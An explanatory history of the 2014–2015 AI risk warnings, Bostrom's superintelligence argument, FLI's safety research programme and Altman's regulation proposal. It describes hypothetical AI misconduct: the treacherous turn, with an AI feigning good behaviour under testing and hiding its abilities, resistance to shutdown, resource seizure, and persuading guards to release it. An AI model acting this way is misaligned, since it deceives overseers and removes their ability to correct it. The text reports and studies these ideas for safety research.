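# How governments and companies responded to the AI risk warnings of 2014 and 2015

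## The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Between May 2014 and January 2015, the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking, Tesla and SpaceX chief Elon Musk, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates publicly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day endanger humanity. All three were talking about machines that nobody had yet built. The idea was old. The computer scientist David Dowe recalled in The Conversation in December 2014 that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the field, had in 1967 called the dangers of very intelligent machines "very serious" and had wanted people to think hard about them before the machines arrived. Hawking, Musk and Gates had a far larger audience, and within about two years donors, companies and governments had all responded in some way.

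Three terms are central to the warnings. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do, which is roughly what Hawking meant by "full artificial intelligence". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. An existential risk, a term from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of that definition can cover a future in which people survive but permanently lose any real say in what happens.

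### Who said what

The first warning, *Stephen Hawking*, appeared in the British newspaper The Independent in May 2014. Although the heading named only Hawking, he had signed the article with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Tegmark put the piece together and recruited the others, according to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*. The four hoped that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty. They listed its dangers from nearest to most distant: weapons that choose their own targets, economic upheaval, and machines that could repeatedly improve their own design. In the short term, they wrote, the impact of AI depends on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at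 all". They complained that hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes was studying the matter. The University of Cambridge (2014), whose Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had three of the four on its advisory board, fairly described the article as a call for more research, since it did not ask for a law or a halt.

Musk warned about AI in two Twitter messages on 3 August 2014, reprinted in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014). He recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He also hoped that humanity was not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but added that this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main program.

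Musk came closer to giving a reason at a Vanity Fair conference in San Francisco on 8 October. He described a hypothetical machine that improves itself and whose "utility function", the measure of success it works to maximise, is harmful to people. A program meant to get rid of spam e-mail, he said, might determine that the best way was to get rid of humans. The audience laughed, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk*.

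Musk made his best-known remark later that month at MIT, when an audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* gives his full answer. Musk said that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, it was "probably" AI, and that he was increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight. He said people developing AI were "summoning the demon", and compared them to the man in stories who is sure he can control the demon with his pentagram and holy water.

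Hawking spoke about AI again on 2 December, when the BBC interviewed him about the new software he used to speak, which learned how he thought and suggested his next word. When the interviewer asked about AI more generally, Hawking replied that primitive forms of AI had proved very useful but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". It would take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster, he said, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "would be superseded".

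Gates was the mildest of the three. He took questions on Reddit on 28 January 2015 (Engadget, *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI*, 2015), and one user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. According to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*, he replied that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be positive "if we manage it well", but that a few decades later their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He said he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. The Week's *Bill Gates* pointed out that he disagreed with Eric Horvitz, a senior member of Microsoft's research division, who had said days earlier that he did not see any great risk in AI.

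### What the headlines made of it

Journalists made much of this sound stronger, sometimes by moving a single phrase. The four scientists had written that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history". The website io9 reported Hawking as claiming that AI itself could be the worst mistake. Klee, in *Stephen Hawking did not just predict the end of civilization*, objected that the scientists wanted closer attention to long-term outcomes and had not asked anyone to stop AI research.

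The press misreported Musk too. The headline of Raw Story's *Elon Musk increasingly probable that artificial intelligence will be more dangerous than nukes* (2014) merges his two August messages and applies the probability he gave for the boot loader to the comparison with nuclear weapons. Pasick's headline changes Musk's "AI" to "robots", although the Bostrom book Musk was recommending is about minds and has little to do with robot bodies. After the MIT event, Kedmey's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014) reported that Musk had called for an international regulatory framework, although he had qualified the suggestion with "maybe".

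The BBC's headline for the December interview, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, was by contrast close to what Hawking said. The BBC's quotation left out only the opening words "But I think", which Ingham and Mollard (2014) kept in *Artificial intelligence*, their report for the news agency AFP. Associated Press' *Hawking* (2014) used "extinct" where he had spoken of the end of the human race and of humans being superseded, which is a natural reading but not the only one. Hawking did say the alarming sentence himself, though he later agreed with a questioner that the media often misrepresented such statements.

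### The argument behind the warnings

Musk had been reading the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which came out in the summer of 2014. Bostrom had already published the main parts of that argument, some of them in a short essay with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that an AI as good as its engineers at designing AI could improve its own design. Each gain would make it better at finding the next, so it might soon far surpass human ability. The mathematician Irving Good had called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The change could be even more sudden if the right software proves hard to find while computers keep getting cheaper. By the time someone finds it, there would be enough hardware to run many copies of the new AI, which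 could quickly outnumber people. The first superintelligence might then gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to shape the future alone.

That would be no threat if its goals matched ours. Bostrom's next claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence does not guarantee such a match. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that this skill can serve more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on an island. The thesis concerns only what is possible, and it would matter little if engineers could easily give a machine good goals. Bostrom thinks they could not. In *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Miles asked him about a machine whose goal was to make humans happy. Bostrom answered that somebody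 would first have to define happiness. A machine that took it to mean pleasure might put electrodes in every human brain.

A goal can be dangerous without being sinister. Agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, because staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources help with almost any task. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. Muehlhauser and Bostrom imagine a machine whose goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a then unsolved mathematical problem. The machine would have a use for the resources people need to live. In Bostrom's more famous example, the machine makes paperclips. It has reason to get rid of people because they might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms it could use. Miles suggested a limit of 100 paperclips a day for ten days. Bostrom replied that the machine would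 still act to raise the probability that it had made exactly that number, and could keep recounting them with ever larger instruments.

The last step is loss of control, which Bostrom argues engineers could not reliably prevent by testing the machine in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well. A sufficiently intelligent system with harmful goals would work out that good behaviour leads to release, and would behave well until nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". The philosopher John Danaher, who set out this chapter of the book premise by premise on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), found the argument plausible but thought that accepting it had serious consequences. He reasoned that if no test result can rule out a treacherous turn, then no evidence can ever show a system to be safe, and a dangerous AI might already exist and be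 hiding its abilities. Danaher expected Bostrom to say that the probability of a treacherous turn falls as reassuring evidence accumulates, but did not find this in the chapter.

The premises in Danaher's version imply only that a first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that end in human extinction. Bostrom went further and told Miles that, as matters stood, catastrophe was the more likely outcome. His stronger claim depends on estimates of how fast the change would come and how hard it is to specify a good goal, and reasonable people could differ widely on both.

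Musk's spam filter example covers the whole argument, in which a machine improves itself and pursues an innocent goal by murderous means. Hawking's BBC answer covers only the self-improvement. He spoke as if people would lose an evolutionary race, and a biologist on Reddit later objected that AI need not compete for anything, because it has not been through natural selection. Hawking's reply, which Tegmark (2015) reproduced that October in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, added the missing parts. He granted that a designed machine could have any goals, but said an extremely intelligent one would probably seek survival and resources as a step towards them. He thought the danger was competence rather than malice, and compared it to someone who floods an anthill for a hydroelectric project, who need not hate ants.

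### An earlier inquiry, and AI in 2014

AI researchers had examined such fears before and were largely unworried. In 2008 Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later argued publicly against the warnings. The panel had three groups, which covered the pace of AI and the fear of losing control, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to consider the risks of recombinant DNA.

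Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panel's first group proposed telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. The interim report gives little reasoning for this view beyond the remark that AI scientists themselves found progress somewhat disappointing. The panelists did see value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could assess its likelihood. Horvitz later set up a standing study of AI's effects at Stanford University, which he traced to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

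Five years later, the pace of progress was no longer disappointing. Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, told an audience that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. In 2012 a program from the University of Toronto had won ImageNet, a contest in recognising the objects in photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15 per cent of the pictures, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. It used deep learning, in which a network of many layers of simple units adjusts itself to examples. The core ideas dated from the 1980s but, as Selman explained, had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. In December 2013 DeepMind, a small London company, described a program that learned seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score, and outplayed a human expert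 at three of them. Google bought the company a month later. But Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, described the AI of the day as mostly specialised, superhuman at some tasks and without general intelligence. Selman counted common sense among the unknowns. In his example, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and a machine has to work out whether "it" means the ball or the table.

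### The kinds of response

Selman said that more researchers now thought human-level AI was approaching, but that they had not agreed on what to do about it. Opinion outside the field was just as divided. Some people wanted to fund research on keeping advanced AI under control, a problem that Bostrom estimated in August 2014 "maybe six people" worked on full time. An open letter in January 2015 and $10 million from Musk started this effort. Musk also wanted governments to regulate AI. Other people, and soon Musk too, concluded that the safest course was for careful developers to build the technology themselves, within limits they set. Google had already set up an ethics committee after buying DeepMind.

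Many AI researchers thought the fear itself was misplaced, while others put the effects of existing technology first. Ben Medlock was a co-founder of Swiftkey, which had helped to build Hawking's new speech software. Speaking to the BBC for *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*, he welcomed Hawking's intervention but advised taking any talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt". He instead asked whether a driverless car should protect the person inside it or the person in the road.

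## The call for safety research

Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had signed the Independent article with Hawking, called on AI researchers to do safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what their designers intend and remain under human control. Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit that began in 2014 and relied almost entirely on volunteers. Between January and July 2015, FLI held a private conference, published an open letter that thousands of people signed, and chose 37 teams to share about $7 million, most of it from Musk.

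### The case for starting early

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark made the fullest case for safety research in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an early version of which accompanied the open letter in January 2015. Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The three acknowledged that researchers disagreed widely about the chance of building machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, but thought few would say with great confidence that it was negligible, because experts had a poor record with such predictions. For example, Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that a non-negligible chance was enough to justify modest spending on research, just as a small chance of fire is enough to justify insuring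 a house. By this reasoning, people can support the same work whether they expect AGI in ten years or a hundred.

The work would also take a long time. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), warned in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that the problems would become harder the longer people waited. He accepted that most experts put human-level AI decades away or more. "But we need that time", he wrote, because engineers still had to learn how to understand and control such systems, and laws and economies would have to change as well. In the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Tegmark gave another reason to start early. People learned to handle fire largely by making mistakes, but he thought planning ahead was a better strategy for nuclear weapons or future strong AI.

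Companies were unlikely to pay for this research unprompted. Russell and colleagues pointed out that once AI leaves the laboratory, even small gains in performance can be worth a lot of money, which attracts more investment. They saw no comparable tradition of research on what the technology was for, since AI researchers had mostly developed techniques without a particular purpose in mind. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and FLI, who compared advanced AI to a rocket. The builders first try to maximise acceleration, he said, but once the rocket picks up speed they also need to think about steering.

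Russell and colleagues "vigorously" rejected the label "anti-AI" and said that AI researchers had a duty to make sure their work had good effects.

One weakness of the comparison with insurance is that a householder knows roughly what a policy will pay, whereas nobody in 2015 knew whether research done then would be useful for machines of unknown design. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, called this uncertainty the most significant risk when it helped to pay for the grants. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to reduce the risk in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* by including only problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would raise and that other researchers might not solve in the normal course of their work. This makes wasted effort less likely,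 but it assumes that someone can recognise such problems in advance.

### The conference in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first presented the argument to a large group of AI researchers at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) dates the meeting to 2 to 5 January 2015. The annual report counts 79 participants. Tallinn paid for the event.

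The organisers invited no journalists and did not announce the conference until it was over. They applied the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear at a meeting but may not reveal who said it. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the conference "a genuinely secretive event" and complained that FLI would not supply a full list of attendees. FLI wanted researchers to speak candidly, and it later published the programme and the participants' names.

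Companies played a large part from the start. Five of the eleven people on the scientific organising committee worked for Google or Microsoft: Horvitz, Google's research director Peter Norvig, and the three founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, sat on the panel about law and ethics. The Future of Life Institute's booklet of participants, *The Future of AI* (2015), also lists a senior manager from Google's public policy team and the head of executive communications for its research division.

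The programme covered economics, the prospects for human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. On Sunday morning Hassabis and others discussed whether and when people would build human-level AI, and the organisers asked them to leave its consequences until the afternoon. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk then spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The panel included Legg, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who had written about the danger for years, and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of a technological "singularity". Small groups also had about two hours each afternoon to talk on the beach.

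According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review*, few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and "essentially everyone" had signed the open letter by the end of the long weekend. But the signatures don't measure opinion in the field, because FLI had chosen the guests, and many of them already worked on safety.

### The January letter

FLI published the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 January 2015. It is only a few paragraphs long, and most of it describes progress in AI and the good that could follow, including perhaps the end of disease and poverty. The signatories recommend more research to ensure that increasingly capable systems are robust and beneficial, and write that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

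A company researcher could sign the letter without embarrassing an employer. It does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", and its only hint of danger is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The signatories did not ask for regulation or for anyone to slow down. They presented their request as a continuation of work begun by the AAAI, the field's own scientific society, with its 2008–09 panel, whose members had mostly been sceptical of an intelligence explosion.

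Company researchers may have helped to write the letter. When AI Magazine printed it at the end of 2015, again under the title *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the editors credited ten authors, six of them from companies: Horvitz, DeepMind's three founders, and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of the AI start-up Vicarious. But the same ten names come first in FLI's list of signatories, in the same order, so the magazine may have copied the top of the list.

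CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatories on the first day, and FLI had over 8,600 by the end of the year. All of DeepMind's founders signed. Signatories from Google included Norvig, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who also worked at the University of Toronto. Horvitz and Christopher Bishop of Microsoft signed, as did Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. Other signatories included Hawking, Musk and Oren Etzioni, who later publicly criticized the warnings.

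Signatories like these made it hard to dismiss safety research as a concern only of people outside the field. Their signatures are much weaker evidence of how many researchers shared Hawking's fears. Horvitz, who saw no great risk in AI, could sign without contradicting himself, because a person can favour research on making AI reliable while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely.

### The research priorities

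The paper by Russell and colleagues turned the letter's general request into a list of short-term and long-term questions. Hassabis and Horvitz were among the many people who commented on drafts. The list began with economics. Russell and his colleagues wanted to know which jobs machines would take over, in what order, and what would happen to the wages of the people who had done them. Governments might respond with better education, changes to taxes or a basic income. The researchers noted that some groups, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of present-day Qatar, have lived comfortably without needing to work, and suggested studying why such groups did or didn't flourish. They also doubted that national income per head would remain a good guide to welfare in a heavily automated economy.

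"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" began its legal questions with liability. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, it said, their makers might still face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths. A law that punished the makers for every one of those deaths could keep a life-saving product off the roads. The paper also asked how a car should weigh a small risk of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property, and how AI that can interpret camera footage and e-mail would affect privacy. It took no side on banning autonomous weapons, but asked whether a ban could define autonomy precisely enough to be enforced. That July, Russell and FLI helped launch a separate letter calling for a ban.

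The rest of the paper is about computer science. It divides the ways an AI system can go wrong into four areas of research: verification, validity, security and control.

Verification means proving that a system meets its written specification, which the paper sums up as "Did I build the system right?" Programmers had already done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, by checking the code mathematically against a formal description of what it should do. The proof gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. A robot is harder to verify because its designer knows only part of the world it will operate in, and a system that learns is harder still. Learning theory can sometimes guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, a program's error will be no greater than *ε*. But most such guarantees assume unrealistically simple conditions, and even then the program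 may need an impractical amount of data before *δ* and *ε* are small enough to be useful.

A system can pass every such proof and still do harm, which is the problem of validity: "Did I build the right system?" A proof about an AI system takes the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions *φ*, then the behaviour satisfies requirements *ψ*". The assumptions may be false. A proof that a car stays in its lane might assume visible lane markings, and would not apply when snow covers them. The requirements may also be wrong. Russell and colleagues give an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, its best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. This is the same mistake as in Bostrom's electrode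 example, but one an engineer could make at work. Russell and colleagues point out that no proof can rule it out, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check the specification against.

Security research aims to stop outsiders from manipulating a system. The paper mentions Heartbleed, a programming error discovered in 2014 that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from the memory of web servers. An AI system that runs on software with this kind of error is open to the same attacks, even if its designers chose its goals well.

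The fourth area, control, concerns what people can do once a system is running: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The paper's example is a self-driving car that sometimes has to hand over to a person. Its designers need a way to decide when the car should hand over and to make sure the driver is ready.

The long-term part of the paper revisits the same four areas for machines far more capable than any of 2015, and it includes the concerns missing from the letter. For verification, a machine that redesigns itself would ideally prove that each new version is safe. But the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent formal system of sufficient power can prove its own consistency, so the machine could not straightforwardly prove that an equally powerful successor reasons reliably. For validity, the paper expresses doubt that anyone could write down all human values, and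 suggests inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want by watching what they do. Security might mean building a "container" around the AI to protect the world from the system as well as the system from attackers. Control would require a "corrigible" system, one that does not resist shutdown or correction.

The paper used the same headings twice, presenting the loss of control over a superintelligence as a larger version of problems that engineers already knew. This helped make the subject respectable. It also gave funders a reason to pay for work on cars and household robots as a first step towards safe AGI, although it was uncertain how much of that work would carry over. The paper noted that little research existed on, for instance, whether a concept a machine had learned in one setting would still apply in a radically new one.

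### From Musk's donation to the awards

Musk funded the programme four days after the letter came out. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, reports his explanation of 15 January, which was that leading researchers in the field were calling AI safety important. He said he agreed with them and was committing $10 million to support research. The signatories had put it more cautiously, and their letter does not use the word "safety".

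FLI offered $6 million of the sum in a first round of grants. Applicants could seek money for a project of up to three years or for a new research centre on policy and forecasting. FLI would not fund work that aimed simply to make AI more capable. It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable, including work on near-term problems that might be a step towards long-term solutions. Short outlines were due by 1 March, and applicants who passed the first stage had until 17 May to write a full proposal.

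Nearly 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million. Sixteen reviewers assessed the proposals, and a panel met in late June to decide the awards. FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July, about one in eight applicants.

Open Philanthropy had followed the process closely and was considering adding money if good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Howie Lempel, a staff member who had been in Puerto Rico, led its review of the first-round applications together with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and later the head of the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising projects without funding. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million, and it eventually gave $1,186,000.

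Part of the reason was a condition on Musk's gift that FLI spend it evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project drew only on the first year's money, so FLI could not fund short projects and still spend the whole $6 million. Open Philanthropy had no such limit on its money. Its staff also persuaded some applicants to spread their work over a longer period, which made more of them eligible for Musk's money.

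Open Philanthropy's other reason was concern for the future of the field. It regarded this as the first attempt to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety, and worried that good researchers whose proposals were rejected might lose interest in the subject. It expected some of the projects to find money elsewhere, but thought a successful first round was valuable in itself.

In an unusually frank account of the grant, Open Philanthropy said it felt that FLI, which wanted its money as well as its advice, had given too favourable an impression of how many first-round proposals were very strong. FLI had also told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn before the second round, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason. It thought this might help explain why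 deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Only one of the 37 project titles refers to a deep network. This was a serious gap because deep learning was behind most of the recent progress in AI.

Some of the winners had close ties to the organisers. Russell and Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at the University of Padua, both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. Their projects received $342,727 and $275,000, the two largest grants apart from the one for a research centre. Such overlaps were hard to avoid in so small a field. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the June meeting and thought the panel had judged consistently on quality, without favouring either established academics or the existing safety groups. But GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) discloses that one of the staff involved was a friend and former colleague of Dewey, who helped to run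 the competition, and that several others had ties to applicants.

### What the grants were for

FLI put the total at about $7 million, although the individual awards in its annual report add up to roughly $6.7 million. The largest by far was $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre led by Bostrom. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, Bostrom told reporters that the centre would study the long-term effects of AI and the policies that might reduce its risks. He said that "unregulated and unconstrained development" could be dangerous, a stronger warning than any in the January letter.

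Four of the other awards paid for conferences, workshops and training. The remaining 32 went to research projects and averaged about $150,000, enough for a small team at best. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her $49,310 would pay a part-time researcher for about a year to work on forecasting when human-level AI would arrive.

The project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describe a wide range of work. Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212 to improve how machines infer human preferences from behaviour. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best way to get what they want. A program using them would infer that a student who puts off an essay until the night before it is due prefers to write in a rush. Evans wanted algorithms that allowed for procrastination, impulse and poor planning.

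Thomas Dietterich, the president of AAAI, received $200,000 to study what he called "unknown unknowns", features of the world that a system's designers had not anticipated. His team planned to build systems that detect when something is unlike anything they have encountered, and then act cautiously or request human help. Such a system would first rule out unsafe actions, then look for the most useful one among the rest.

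At MIRI, Fallenstein received $250,000 for much more abstract work, including simple mathematical models of corrigible agents. The proposal cites the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published the equation for a rocket's motion in 1903, decades before anyone could build a rocket that reached space. It was a good example of useful theory preceding a technology, but Tsiolkovsky could work from Newton's mechanics, and nobody had an equally secure theory of intelligence.

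Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked for only $50,000. He thought that having humans approve every decision was safe but would become slow and expensive as AI improved. Instead, a system might predict what a human overseer would have done and act on the prediction. Christiano saw that the prediction could be wrong, and that people might be unable to judge decisions in subjects too complex for them to follow.

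Other projects had little to do with superintelligence. Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to examine what "meaningful human control" of weapons should mean. Michael Webb, at Stanford, received $76,318 to study taxation in an economy where machines do most of the work. As more people lose their jobs, the state must raise more money from those still earning, and high taxes may discourage the progress that tax revenue depends on.

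FLI expected most of the teams to start by September 2015 and planned to fund them for up to three years. It kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's donation for whichever lines of research turned out to be most promising.

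## The call for regulation

The signatories of the January letter asked only for research, but Musk also wanted governments involved. CBS News reported that in his MIT answer of October 2014 he had suggested oversight, "maybe at the national and international level", so that people would not do "something very foolish". He named no specific law, agency or rule. About four months later, Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and advises start-ups, proposed some. He thought superintelligence was probably still decades away, but he wanted governments to start regulating its development.

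Altman's reason was that nobody could tell how much time was left. In late February 2015, in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called "superhuman machine intelligence", his term for superintelligence, probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's book and repeated its main argument, adding that people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. He wrote that people were improving software and computers at an exponential rate, and that software that improved itself would add another exponential. Progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", or it might be so gradual that people barely noticed it. Nobody understood human intelligence well enough to know how much was missing, so researchers could be completely off track or "one algorithm away". A government that waited for clear signs of danger might then have no time to pass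 a law. Altman said it was "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that such a machine would be dangerous but put it out of mind as impossible or very far off.

### Musk's meeting with Obama

In April 2023 Musk wrote on Twitter that he had met Barack Obama one on one only once during Obama's presidency, and had used the meeting to encourage AI regulation, not to promote Tesla or SpaceX. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'*, then reported that the two had dined in San Francisco in February 2015. CBS News' *Night On The Town* covered the dinner at the time. Obama had spent the day at a cybersecurity summit at Stanford and gone on to a Democratic fundraiser. A reader would naturally conclude that the dinner was the meeting Musk described.

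Musk's one-on-one meeting with Obama was almost certainly a different occasion from the dinner, and most likely took place on 21 May 2015. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, in an extract published by Time, dates the meeting to May 2015. The Obama Library's *Photographs and Video of Elon Musk (22-16594-F)* lists two visits by Musk to the White House, on 7 April 2014 and 21 May 2015, as well as a private dinner for scientific leaders there on 23 March 2015. According to *Obama Library releases photos of Elon Musk with former president* (2023), the photographs include a one-on-one meeting in the Oval Office. Another shows the two men with a copy of Bloomberg Businessweek dated 18–24 May 2015, with a picture of Musk as a boy on its cover.

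It is harder to establish what they talked about, because every account comes from Musk. He told Isaacson that he had explained the risk and suggested regulation. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), which opened his lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and others, alleges the same. His testimony in April 2026 was less specific. He said "I really just wanted to warn him about AI", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him whether anyone else had claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. Savitt argued more broadly that Musk worried about safety most when somebody else was in charge.

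Musk probably did raise AI oversight with Obama. He had a motive in 2026 to present himself as a guardian of safety, but he had told Isaacson the story before he sued, and he had publicly called for oversight seven months before the meeting. He told Isaacson that "Obama got it", but that he realised AI would not become important enough to Obama for him to act on it. The White House did publish a report on AI in October 2016.

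### Altman's plan

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, published early in March 2015, Altman complained that people had talked a great deal about the danger but hardly at all about what to do. He generally thought governments regulated technology too much, but made an exception "when the survival of humanity is in question". He wanted the US government and all others to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He expected readers to object that his plan was not nearly specific enough, and he agreed. VentureBeat reported the proposal the same day and noted that he set no date for it.

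Altman wrote that the United States would need a new agency because the government had "broken all trust with the tech community over the past couple of years". He was presumably referring to the extent of the National Security Agency's data collection from technology companies, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. He also cited a precedent for government control of private research. The United States had classified SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers, because of the danger it posed.

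The agency would have to deal with people who deliberately misused a powerful AI, for instance to disrupt financial markets or air traffic control, and with systems that behaved in ways their makers had not predicted. Altman expected the first serious dangers to come from humans and machines working together. He then listed five things regulation should do.

Under the first item on the list, observation, governments would look around the world for groups that seemed to be training a very capable AI or getting help from one. Companies working on superhuman AI would also periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how the systems worked.

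Altman next suggested safeguards during development. Beyond "a certain checkpoint", which he did not define, the law might allow work only on air-gapped computers, which have no network connection. It might also require a person to approve each round of a program's self-improvement, and outside experts to review parts of the code. Altman thought these safeguards were worth trying, but he was "not very optimistic" that they would stop anything except accidental errors, since people would always be the weak link. He mentioned the "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments, in which a confined AI tries to talk its human guard into letting it out.

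Altman also proposed operating rules for the first superhuman system. It must cause no direct or indirect harm to humanity. It should detect any other such system under development but take no further action, leaving people to decide how to respond. Otherwise, it should have no effect on the world. Altman equated the ban on harm with the "zeroth law" of the novelist Isaac Asimov, which also forbids a robot to let humanity come to harm through inaction. Asimov's law would therefore require the system to act against a dangerous rival, which Altman's other rules forbid.

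Altman also proposed that governments give "lots of funding" to groups that followed the rules, especially those doing safety research. Finally, he said governments would need some long-term idea of how people could live safely alongside superhuman machines. The most optimistic version he could think of was a merger of humans and machines, but he added that nobody had to settle this yet.

Altman admitted that nobody yet knew how to carry out much of his plan. He wrote of the operating rules, "We currently don't know how to implement any of this". The development safeguards would need a huge amount of research "if it is possible at all", and he thought this research had almost nothing in common with the work then making AI more capable. Observing developers and funding safety research were the remaining measures, and a government with staff and a budget could have started both in 2015. In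 practice, most of his plan for regulation was to do these two things until somebody worked out what the stricter rules should be.

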